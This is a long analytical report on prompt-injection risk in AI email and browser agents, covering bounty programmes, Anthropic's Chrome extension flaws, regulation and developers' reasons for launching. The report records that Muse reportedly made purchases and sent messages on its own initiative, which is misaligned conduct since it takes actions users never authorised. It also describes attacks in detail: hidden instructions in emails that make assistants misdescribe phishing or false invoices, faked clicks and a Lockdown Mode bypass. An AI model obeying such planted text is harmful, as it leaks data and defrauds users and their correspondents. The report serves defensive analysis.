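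Open source helps with repair because outsiders can read the code, look for flaws without asking permission, and fix their own copies the same day. A careful user may be safer than with a closed product whose developer responds slowly. But most people probably don't read code or follow security announcements, and some projects have nobody available to fix flaws. In the study of 63 email applications, only 18 of the developers acknowledged the reported risk.

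Default settings matter most for software that its makers can't recall. Makers of such an agent should ship it with its ability to send messages, buy things and run programs switched off, so that a neglected copy stays fairly harmless.

### From a report to a repair

Developers learn about flaws from their own tests, from customers and from outside researchers. A bounty pays researchers who report a flaw privately instead of selling or using it. Meta opened Muse's bounty programme to everyone on launch day. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

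These sums are large enough to give skilled people a reason to try, but they don't measure the attack success rate. If Meta paid for only three injections in a year, that could mean that Muse resists attacks well or that few good researchers spent time on it. The number of valid reports and the time taken to fix each flaw would be more informative than the maximum reward.

How a developer repairs a flaw depends on where it is. If the model obeyed planted text, the developer can train it to resist similar text. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it and uses it to train later models and the detectors around them. Customers benefit from retraining only when a new model is released, so until then they have to rely on detectors and limits on the agent's tools.

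Anthropic retired its first browser test after attacks stopped succeeding against its newest models. A test that every model passes can no longer rank them, but it is still worth running after each update, because a fix for one attack can make an older one work again.

If the flaw is in the ordinary software around the model, retraining won't help and the developer has to change the code. Researchers found three such flaws in Anthropic's browser extension within five months.

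| What the attacker controlled | Reported to Anthropic | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| A website, which could give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them | 26 December 2025 | Fixed in the version of 15 January 2026 |
| Another browser extension, which could do the same | 27 April 2026 | Partial fix on 6 May |
| Another browser extension, which could fake a click and start one of nine fixed tasks | 21 May 2026 | No fix by 14 July |

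The first repair took 20 days by BeyondMachines' dates, although AI CERTs calls it only a partial fix. The security company LayerX found the second flaw and says that Anthropic's response left the underlying cause in place. Anthropic had stopped other extensions from sending Claude free-form instructions and restricted them to nine fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that this changed what a rogue extension could request, but Claude's extension still did not check which extension had sent the request.

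Another company, Manifold Security, reported the third flaw. Claude's extension couldn't tell a user's click from one that a program had faked, and three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran with no further check, and Manifold rated the severity at 9.6.

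According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying that its record of LayerX's finding already covered the problem and would stay open until there was a complete fix. It marked that record as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold checked the latest version, eight releases later, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News inspected the same version and confirmed this. By 14 July, 54 days after the report, there was still no patch, although Manifold said a single line of code would stop the faked clicks.

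Anthropic had some grounds for giving the flaw a lower priority. An attacker first had to get a rogue extension into the victim's browser, and an approval request still protected most users. The Hacker News called the list of nine tasks a real improvement. But Anthropic had given no public explanation by mid-July, so customers couldn't tell whether a fix was coming or the company had decided to accept the risk. It released another version on 16 July, but Punto Informatico could not establish in *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* whether it fixed the flaw.

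The approval request that limited this flaw is no longer standard, because Claude in Chrome now approves actions that its checking model classifies as safe. That model compares each action with what the user asked for. A faked click would make the attacker's task look like the user's own request, so the check might well let it through. If the flaw had survived until general release, it would have become more dangerous without any change to the faulty code. Whenever developers remove a safeguard, they should review old reports that they closed as low risk.

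Playtech.ro's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome* reports that Google will ban Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants. The ban may help by making rogue extensions harder to distribute, but it doesn't repair the assistants.

### Attacks on real users

Attackers have begun to target AI assistants in real email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing messages aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The recipient saw what looked like ordinary internal correspondence with a protected attachment that would lead to stolen passwords or malicious software. Hidden text in the same message could make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. The email came from a public-sector address and had a good spam rating, which helped it get past filters.

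Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to include a false priority in its summary about a change to a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker. This kind of attack works even if the assistant can't send or buy anything, because the deceived employee makes the payment.

The report is good evidence that people are sending such messages, but not that many people are. Barracuda didn't say how large the campaign was or how often an assistant obeyed. It also sells email protection, so it benefits when customers worry. Anthropic lists monitoring of real use as one source for its attack library, which suggests that it has also seen attempts against customers, but it doesn't say how many.

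Researchers have found many serious flaws, including EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, without finding victims. Developers can reasonably take some comfort from this, because somebody would have noticed if attackers were emptying thousands of inboxes or sending mass mailings through people's agents.

Quiet theft is harder to detect. In many attacks that researchers have demonstrated, the user sees a normal answer while data is sent to the attacker, sometimes from the developer's own servers. A victim who suffers a fraud months later may never connect it with an email that an agent read. The developer has the best records but has commercial reasons not to publicise what it finds. Even Meta's employees, with colleagues who could inspect the system, couldn't tell whether Muse had leaked a stranger's bank balance or made one up.

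A lack of reported attacks doesn't show that few have succeeded. Suppose each successful attack independently has a probability q of becoming public. After N successful attacks, the chance of hearing about none is (1 − q)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/q. If one successful attack in 100 becomes public, hearing of none is consistent with up to about 300 successes, and if one in 1,000 does, with up to about 3,000. Nobody knows q, but it is probably small for thefts that leave no visible trace.

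The number of attacks also depends on how many people use these agents. Few criminals will bother with a product that has 1,000 testers, but one with 10 million downloads is a much better target. A clean record in the early months therefore doesn't show that an agent will be safe once many more people use it.

### When to withdraw an agent

A developer should decide before launch which events would make it withdraw the agent or one of its powers. After launch, customers depend on the product, and each new incident is easy to explain away. The following signs would justify it:

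- **One user's data may have reached another.** The developer should switch off the feature involved until its records show where the data came from. For Muse's bank balances, this would have meant stopping the messages between sessions.
- **An attack works on many accounts with little change.** Anyone can copy it, so the developer should remove the power that the attack uses, such as sending to new addresses, on the day it confirms the report.
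- **The agent gets past a limit that ordinary software enforces.** Developers count on these limits to hold when the model is deceived. Until a repair is ready, the agent shouldn't have the powers that the limit was restraining.
- **A fault returns after the developer has declared it fixed.** The developer has probably misunderstood the cause, so it should stop adding users and powers until someone outside the team has checked the next repair.
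- **A serious flaw passes its deadline without a repair.** Manifold's report was 54 days old with no patch. Anthropic could have switched off the three tasks that read private data while it worked on one.
- **The developer can't reconstruct what the agent did.** If it can't tell an attack from a mistake, it can't measure either, and it has no basis for widening access.

Withdrawing one power is usually enough and disrupts users much less than closing the product. An email agent that can no longer send can still write drafts for users to send themselves. The developer also has to plan for unfinished tasks, because an always-on agent may be watching for a medical appointment or a bill that is due. If it stops without telling anyone, as Muse did when it was watching for tickets, the withdrawal itself can cause harm. Every user should get a message listing the tasks that have stopped.

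## What laws, standards and security agencies ask for

A developer does not need permission from any authority to release an email agent in the United States or the European Union. Security agencies have published detailed advice on building and testing agents, but it is voluntary. The binding rules are more general, and several apply only after data has leaked or an attacker has exploited a flaw. No law or official guidance sets a maximum attack success rate for release.

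### What security agencies and OWASP advise

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Of the two American co-authors, the NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026), the civilian cybersecurity agency, on 1 May.

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most email agents, since an ordinary mailbox contains medical letters, bank statements and sign-in links. But the agencies wrote for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, not for people at home. They also criticise an email assistant that can write to any inbox, which suggests that a more limited one might be acceptable.

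David C proposes a stricter rule, taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger can't search the user's mailbox or send mail from her account, so an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't either. This would stop most of the attacks in the email studies, but it would also stop the agent from looking up an earlier order to answer a new customer's question. David C also advises developers to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal it.

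CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, has mostly advised on testing. It warns developers not to dismiss a severe attack just because it rarely works. In its own tests, data theft seldom succeeded but would have done great harm, while getting the agent to run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous. MeriTalk reports that the centre has also asked companies how they measure and improve their agents' security, so that it can develop guidelines.

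OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of security risks that many companies use as checklists. Its 2025 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers agents with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. OWASP's example is an assistant that needs only to summarise email but uses a tool that can also send it. OWASP's list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, begins with attacks that change an agent's goal.

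| Advice | Permissions | Testing | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on agent hijacking | None | New attacks for each model, repeated attempts, and separate results for each harmful goal | None |
| David C | No more than the writer of the text has | None, but monitor for attacks in progress | None |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | The minimum for the task, with temporary credentials for powerful actions | Red teaming (simulated attacks), and tests at several levels of autonomy | Before any high-impact action. The designer or operator decides which actions qualify, not the agent |
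| OWASP's language-model list | The minimum, with unneeded functions removed | Regular simulated attacks | Before high-risk actions |
| OWASP's agentic list | The minimum for each tool | Regular attempts to change the agent's goal | Before high-impact actions or a change of goal |

The advice is most consistent on permissions, and the evidence supports that advice, since limits on tools reduced successful attacks on email agents far more than warnings did. The case for requiring a person's approval of high-impact actions is weaker, because most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. American officials also disagree about how practical such approval is. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, a border agency official says a human must always be involved, while Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubts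 that his department has the staff for it.

Rojas also said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, but people do roughly that when they connect one to their mailbox. NIST proposed an alternative on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's, with minimal access that can expire or be revoked. It should also leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. A mail provider could then tell whether the user or her agent had sent a message, and cut off the agent without locking her out. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't meet all ten principles.

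NIST has not yet finalised its terms for attacks and defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) set out a draft on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December.

### Why the October practices barely cover prompt injection

NIST's CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. CAISI became CAISSI in 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

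Much of the advice would suit an email agent. Developers should limit the agent's access to what the task needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop it quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they should also assess the risks before deploying it and go ahead only if senior leaders are satisfied.

The practices centre on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks its operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker asked for it. So if planted text makes an agent email private records to a thief, the agencies don't treat that text as the primary cause of a control incident. The event could qualify if the agent sends the same records on its own initiative, the way Muse reportedly made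 some purchases.

The distinction matters to developers, who repair a badly behaved agent differently from a deceived one, but the person whose records were sent suffers the same loss either way. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That is somewhat harsh, because the agencies do tell organisations to take reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them. But these steps are written for control incidents, so a victim of prompt injection can't count on them.

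The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA create no new duty to report. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that organisations should meet their existing legal duties and share further details voluntarily.

### What EU law requires

The cybersecurity duties in the EU's AI Act don't cover most email agents. Article 15 applies to providers of high-risk systems, normally the companies that put them on the market under their own name. It requires them to make these systems resistant to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used or what it produces. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The Act lists sorting job applications as a high-risk use, so the recruitment tool in David C's example would be covered once these duties apply, but it doesn't list general mail assistants, even if they read the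 same CVs.

The Act also covers developers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these developers to test their models against attacks and protect them from intrusion. But these duties concern the model, so they don't normally apply to a company that builds an email agent on another company's model.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies more broadly, to software sold in the EU, including apps and browser extensions, and to the cloud services that software needs to work. An agent that people use only through a website probably falls outside it, as does most open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

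Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They have 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The duty doesn't cover a flaw that only researchers have exploited, with permission, so EchoLeak would not have required a report even if the rule had applied then.

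It is unclear how the duty applies to prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and an agent's tendency to obey planted text seems to fit. But if that tendency is the vulnerability, developers already know about it and can never fix it completely. If each new attack counts separately, a developer may have to report hundreds of small variations. It is probably most workable to read the duty as covering each attack that gets past the product's safeguards and harms someone, but the Act doesn't make that distinction.

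The Act's main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Products must then have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. A strict reading could ban every agent that reads email from strangers, since developers admit they have not solved the problem of planted text. However, the Act ties the requirement to the manufacturer's risk assessment and requires an "appropriate" level of security. A developer could therefore argue that an agent complies if containment prevents planted text from doing serious harm. That argument would be much weaker for an agent with full access to a mailbox and no limit on recipients.

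### What US law requires

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is much older than AI agents and bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A company would risk a deception case if it advertised an agent as safe from planted instructions when its own tests showed otherwise. Candid warnings, such as OpenAI's at the launch of Atlas, make such a case harder to bring.

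Warnings are a weaker defence against a claim of unfairness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. People who have never used the agent can't avoid the harm by reading its warnings. In *FTC v. Neovi*, decided in 2010, a federal appeals court held a company liable for software that fraudsters used to create cheques on other people's bank accounts. Many of the victims weren't its customers, and the fraudsters' crimes didn't excuse the company. Unlike those fraudsters, an email agent's user has honest purposes, but the case shows that the FTC can act on behalf of people who aren't a company's customers. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

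All 50 states also require notice of some data breaches. In California, since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law may help less with prompt injection than it seems to, because a developer would more naturally blame the attacker. Defendants can also still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

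Voluntary advice can matter under these general rules, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may look at what security agencies had recommended by then. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agent standards may influence what companies require from suppliers, and possibly what regulators expect in some industries.

### The lack of a pass mark

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both require an appropriate level of security, and American law generally requires reasonable care. Neither requirement sets a number that a tester could check before launch.

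One reason for this, according to ASD's ACSC and its partners, is that current tests are sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The version of Claude that CAISI tested, for example, would have met a 20% limit on successful known attacks, but CAISI's new attacks usually hijacked it. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for whichever test the regulator chose.

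But without a required score, developers judge themselves by standards they can change. A regulator could avoid the worst of both problems by requiring developers to have the finished product tested independently and to publish the results, instead of requiring a particular score. The public contest that CAISI helped to analyse suggests such testing would be useful, because more capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack.

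### A stolen passport scan

Suppose Daniel emails a scan of his passport to his friend Maria so that she can book their holiday. A thief sends Maria an email containing planted instructions, and her agent forwards the scan to the thief. Daniel has never used the agent or agreed to its terms.

The reporting deadlines begin only when somebody discovers the attack. Maria may see nothing unusual, so discovery will often depend on the developer's monitoring. If the agent is an app covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer then has 24 hours to send its early warning. That Act doesn't require the developer to tell Daniel, who isn't a user.

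The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, might apply when an attack on an agent exposes personal data. It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, as it probably is with a stolen passport scan, the controller must also tell the person concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

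Maria has no such duty, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The developer may be the controller, although it could argue that it only handles Maria's mail on her behalf. If Maria were a travel agent, her firm would normally be the controller, and the developer would have to alert the firm.

California law protects a name combined with a passport number, and since January 2026 it has given businesses 30 days to notify people of a breach. But only a business that owns or licenses the data has to tell Daniel. A business that merely stores it has to tell the owner, who might be Maria here. The developer might therefore have to tell only her, and perhaps nobody would have to tell Daniel.

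The thief is liable, but Daniel will probably never find him. Under the GDPR, Daniel could seek compensation from the developer, and he might not have to wait for someone to misuse his passport. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of misuse can count as damage. It also ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate. A developer that let its agent send attachments to any address would struggle to prove this, because so much published advice recommends against it.

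The EU's new Product Liability Directive would be of limited help to Daniel. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including online services, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove negligence or have bought the product, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the directive covers only injury, which can include medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or private data. Copying a passport scan doesn't count as losing it, and the directive excludes claims based only on a breach of privacy or a financial loss. Maria would have a much better claim if the planted email had made the agent delete her family photographs.

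Daniel could sue the developer for negligence in an American court. He would have to show that it owed him reasonable care even though he wasn't a customer, and that its failure to take that care caused his loss. Federal courts also require a concrete injury, so he would have a stronger case after a fraud than before one. He might also argue that Maria was careless if she had let the agent send anything without asking her, but most people would find it hard to say what a careful user should have known.

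### How far terms of service reach

Suppose the terms Maria accepted make her responsible for everything the agent does in her account. Daniel didn't agree to them, so they can't remove his claim against the developer. But if he won, the developer might try to recover the money from Maria under a clause that makes users cover such costs.

EU courts can refuse to enforce a standard term that is unfair to a consumer. A term that made Maria pay for a weakness she could neither see nor repair could well be unfair. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability under it. American courts are usually more willing to enforce limits that users have accepted, but California law doesn't let a company use a contract to avoid responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or breaches of the law.

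A business that uses an agent can't expect to shift the blame to the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and no attacker had caused the chatbot's mistake.

Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviews the contract. That makes sense when the agent buys what the user asked for. It isn't settled whether a purchase still counts as the user's if a stranger's email caused the agent to make it, and the seller may have had no way to know that the order wasn't genuine.

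## The reasons developers give for launching, and the replies

No law sets how well an email agent must resist attacks before launch, so developers decide for themselves whether it is ready. They have launched such agents while admitting that planted text can still make them act against their users, and have given several reasons for doing so. Some of these reasons only justify releasing some kind of agent, but a developer also has to justify the powers it gives the agent and its choice of customers.

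### Waiting for a complete solution

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection with "scams and social engineering on the web" to argue against holding agents to an impossible standard. People use email and bank online even though criminals defraud some of them. If developers could release only agents that nobody can deceive, they might never release one that reads email. OpenAI therefore aims to make attacks rarer and to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation".

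The comparison with scams has become more accurate as attacks have changed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than simple commands to ignore the user. People also fall for plausible lies about the state of a mailbox, so even much better models will probably believe some of them.

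But people tolerate scams partly because card companies refund many fraudulent payments and banks delay some suspicious transfers, which limits the losses. Once an agent has forwarded a private email to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off makes sense "for everyday users right now". He agrees with OpenAI that prompt injection will remain a long-term problem, but he objects that developers haven't set clear enough boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Developers could set much clearer boundaries without solving prompt injection, for example by letting an agent draft email but not send it. So they have options besides launching now and waiting for a perfect defence.

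OpenAI is right that it is unreasonable to demand zero risk. But its argument applies equally to an agent that attackers fool half the time and one they fool once in a million attempts, so it is no use for deciding how resistant an agent should be, or what an agent with that much resistance should be able to do.

### Layers of defence

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, argued for layered defenses the day after Atlas launched. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said OpenAI had added "overlapping guardrails and safety measures". These included training the model to ignore planted instructions, detecting and blocking attacks, and responding rapidly to new ones. Willison (2025) answered the statement point by point in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

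Layers of defense can reduce risk a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, one in 10 still gets through. Shared failures are a real danger when several layers are language models, because wording that works on the agent may also work on the model checking it. A developer therefore has to measure the layers together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

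Willison worries that talk of layered defenses creates a false sense of security. In application security, he says, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard makes sense for a chief executive's mailbox, since breaking into it is worth weeks of an attacker's time, but it is too strict for mass emails that reuse a known template. Stopping 99% of those attacks would spare most of the victims.

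He was more positive about the rapid response. OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users, so a successful attack should work only briefly, although it still harms its first victims. Another security researcher disagreed in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), calling it a "PR strategy" to block one prompt after another, because attackers can now generate new ones automatically.

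Blocking still helps against the many attackers who copy other people's attacks, but always-on agents may leave less time for it. Atlas read a planted email only when its user asked for help with her mail, so a mass mailing would have taken effect over hours or days. An agent that reads every message on arrival could carry out the attacker's instructions in thousands of mailboxes before the developer noticed the first case.

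Meta's version of the argument is better because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Sheasha writes that any agent like Muse will make mistakes and "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", so Meta tried to limit what Muse could do if an attack succeeded. He expects this to make mistakes much rarer and less damaging.

This is a sound way to design an agent, but reducing the damage doesn't show that the remaining damage is acceptable. Meta's limits mainly protect passwords and the machine, and block actions that no policy allows. Most of the failures that Reuters reported in November seem to have involved only access that Muse already had.

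Layers of defense can therefore justify giving an agent more powers than would be safe with its model alone, but the developer must justify each power separately. For example, a virtual machine is a good reason to let an agent run code, but not to let it email strangers.

### Learning from real use

In March 2023, OpenAI said it was releasing ChatGPT plugins gradually "so we can study their real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges". Such study can reveal failures like Muse's unprompted messages about bank balances.

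Learning from real use is a weaker reason to launch when the developer already knows about the danger. Before OpenAI released plugins, its testers had used them to send fraudulent email. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert who had tested GPT-4 for the company, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked leaving humans "out of the loop", and asked for much more robust safety evaluations. Willison warned in The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* that giving models tools turned prompt injection into "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". Two months after the launch, Johann Rehberger demonstrated email theft, which mostly confirmed what OpenAI had been told.

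OpenAI had been more careful with the plugins it built itself. Its browser could retrieve web pages but not submit forms, and its tool for running code had no internet access. It admitted that this made the code tool less useful, but thought it was "the right initial tradeoff". As Willison (2023) described it, Rehberger's attack combined two plugins from other companies, one that opened web pages and one that could read Gmail. OpenAI could have kept that combination in testing while it learned how people used its own restricted plugins.

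What a developer learns after launch also depends on which reports it accepts. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty programme for safety problems, including attacks that hijack its agents. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), a reported attack has to work at least half the time, and the programme excludes problems that are widely known or easy to find.

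The rule presumably saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes. But it excludes an attack that works 10% of the time, which would succeed about 100 times if sent to 1,000 people. OpenAI's separate programme for security vulnerabilities may accept some reports of such attacks. A better rule would accept lower success rates if the researcher had run enough trials to establish them.

Developers can also learn a lot without customers by running attacks on the finished product with invented mailboxes. They need large releases mainly to find rare failures. If a failure independently affects one user in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of it happening at least once, and must also notice when it does. This supports widening access gradually, but not giving the first 300,000 users every capability at once.

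### The user's choice

Stuckey told Atlas users that OpenAI had "designed Atlas to give you controls to help protect yourself". Users could run the agent in "logged out mode", without access to their accounts. On sensitive sites, "watch mode" would pause the agent if they moved to another tab.

There is a good case for leaving some of these decisions to users. A person knows better than OpenAI whether her mailbox contains mostly newsletters or her clients' medical records. She may also have a good reason to accept a risk, such as running a business alone and being unable to keep up with her mail. The Custom Rules for dots let her make finer distinctions than Atlas did.

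Willison thought logged-out mode was "very smart", but it doesn't protect email, because an agent can't manage a mailbox it isn't signed in to. He argued that when an agent is signed in, the developer leaves security decisions to users, which is an unfair burden on almost anyone. He also tried watch mode on GitHub and an online bank, and both times Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. A quick test on two sites doesn't show how often watch mode failed, but a user who relied on it for online banking might have been unprotected without knowing.

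According to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*, OpenAI found related problems when its testers tried to hijack dots and extract sensitive information. They saw room for improvement in how dots disclose such information and ask for confirmation, both of which heavily affect a user's control over an agent.

George Chalhoub, an assistant professor at University College London, says most people who download AI browsers don't understand what they are sharing, so "they're not really opting in knowingly" (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). He cited no survey, but his view fits the experiment in which most paid testers approved a dangerous command, and the case of the Meta employee who was surprised that her agent could read her Signal messages.

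Even a well-informed user can consent only for herself. A friend's agent forwarded Daniel's passport scan, and Daniel had no settings to adjust. Meredith Whittaker has proposed letting apps block agents, which would give people like him some protection.

An employer can decide whether its staff use these agents. In December 2025 the consultancy Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now. This is sensible for a company that can't control what a browser agent reads or sends, although some employees may then use an agent on their own devices, where the company can't monitor it. The advice seems less suitable for a restricted agent that the company has tested itself.

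A user's choice to run an agent is a good justification for risking her own time and money, as long as she understands the risks and the default settings are cautious, but a poor one for exposing her correspondents' private information.

### The small number of known victims

Developers seldom openly cite how few people have been harmed as evidence that agents are safe. OpenAI came close in December 2025, when it said it was "discovering novel attack strategies internally before they show up in the wild". Companies have sold browser agents for nearly two years, and researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws without finding victims.

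A recent example involves Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle highly sensitive information. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way round it, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports. In their most serious demonstration, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT silently sent a user's messages to an attacker during the chat. OpenAI told the researchers on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the permissions that allowed this, and they confirmed that the method no longer worked. The research doesn't document mass theft of real conversations, according to InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026).

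The lack of known victims is also weak evidence, because the theft in this case was silent and a victim would have had nothing to report. OpenAI's remark about the most effective "real-world versions" of prompt injection suggests that the company has seen some attacks. OpenAI could publish how many it has detected and how many succeeded.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added extensive safeguards anyway, according to *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. A biological attack could be far worse than a stolen mailbox, so it was reasonable to take stronger precautions against one. But since OpenAI took those precautions without proof of harm, a lack of confirmed victims shouldn't settle how much protection an email agent needs.

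The record is a modest reason not to withdraw the agents already on sale. It is much weaker evidence about an agent with new powers, because nearly all of it comes from products that did less on their own.

### Benefits and rivals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described dots as "like an AI helper that always has your back" (CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a short trial in which the journalist Casey Newton found some support for this. His dot turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding his lease and checking city websites and budget documents.

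Many people evidently want such help. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that more than 35 million people a week were using OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work, which dots can also draw on. That figure measures demand, but not how much time people saved or how much harm the agents' mistakes caused them.

An agent needs access to be useful. Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, told Nolan that if attackers can trick an assistant that has a user's data and privileges, "it is as if you were tricked". Rami McCarthy, a security researcher at Wiz, suggests thinking of an agent's risk as its autonomy multiplied by its access. In December 2025 he argued that browser agents combined moderate autonomy with very high access, and that for most everyday uses they weren't yet valuable enough to justify the risk.

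Dots are probably more useful than the agents McCarthy was judging, but they also work for longer without supervision and connect to thousands of apps. Under his formula, a developer that increases an agent's autonomy has to reduce its access to keep the risk the same. OpenAI does this by making a dot's background research read-only, but the dot regains wider access when its user gives it a task.

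Developers also point to competition. OpenAI said in its plugins announcement that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. By the time dots launched, rivals included Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, according to Digital Trends. If people are going to use an agent anyway, they may be safer with one from a company that monitors attacks and repairs its servers than with an old copy of OpenClaw.

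This is a good argument for serving people who would otherwise use something worse. But a famous company also attracts many people who would never have installed OpenClaw. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Most of those people don't have an agent today, and might not use one if OpenAI didn't offer it.

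Every company can also cite its competitors as a reason to launch. If OpenAI launches because of Meta and Meta because of OpenAI, neither has shown that its own product is safe enough. Meta delayed Muse by about five months for security work despite the competition, and Muse still attracted millions of downloads in its first month. One case doesn't prove that developers can always delay without losing their market, but it weakens the claim that they have to launch immediately to keep it.

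OpenAI and Meta profit from giving agents more to do, which is another reason for outsiders to check their claims about benefits. Business Standard called rapid growth crucial to OpenAI's plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and reported that the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $1 trillion. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta will earn more if the agent buys more. The products may still be useful.

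### A model shelved and an agent launched

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day it launched dots, which run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

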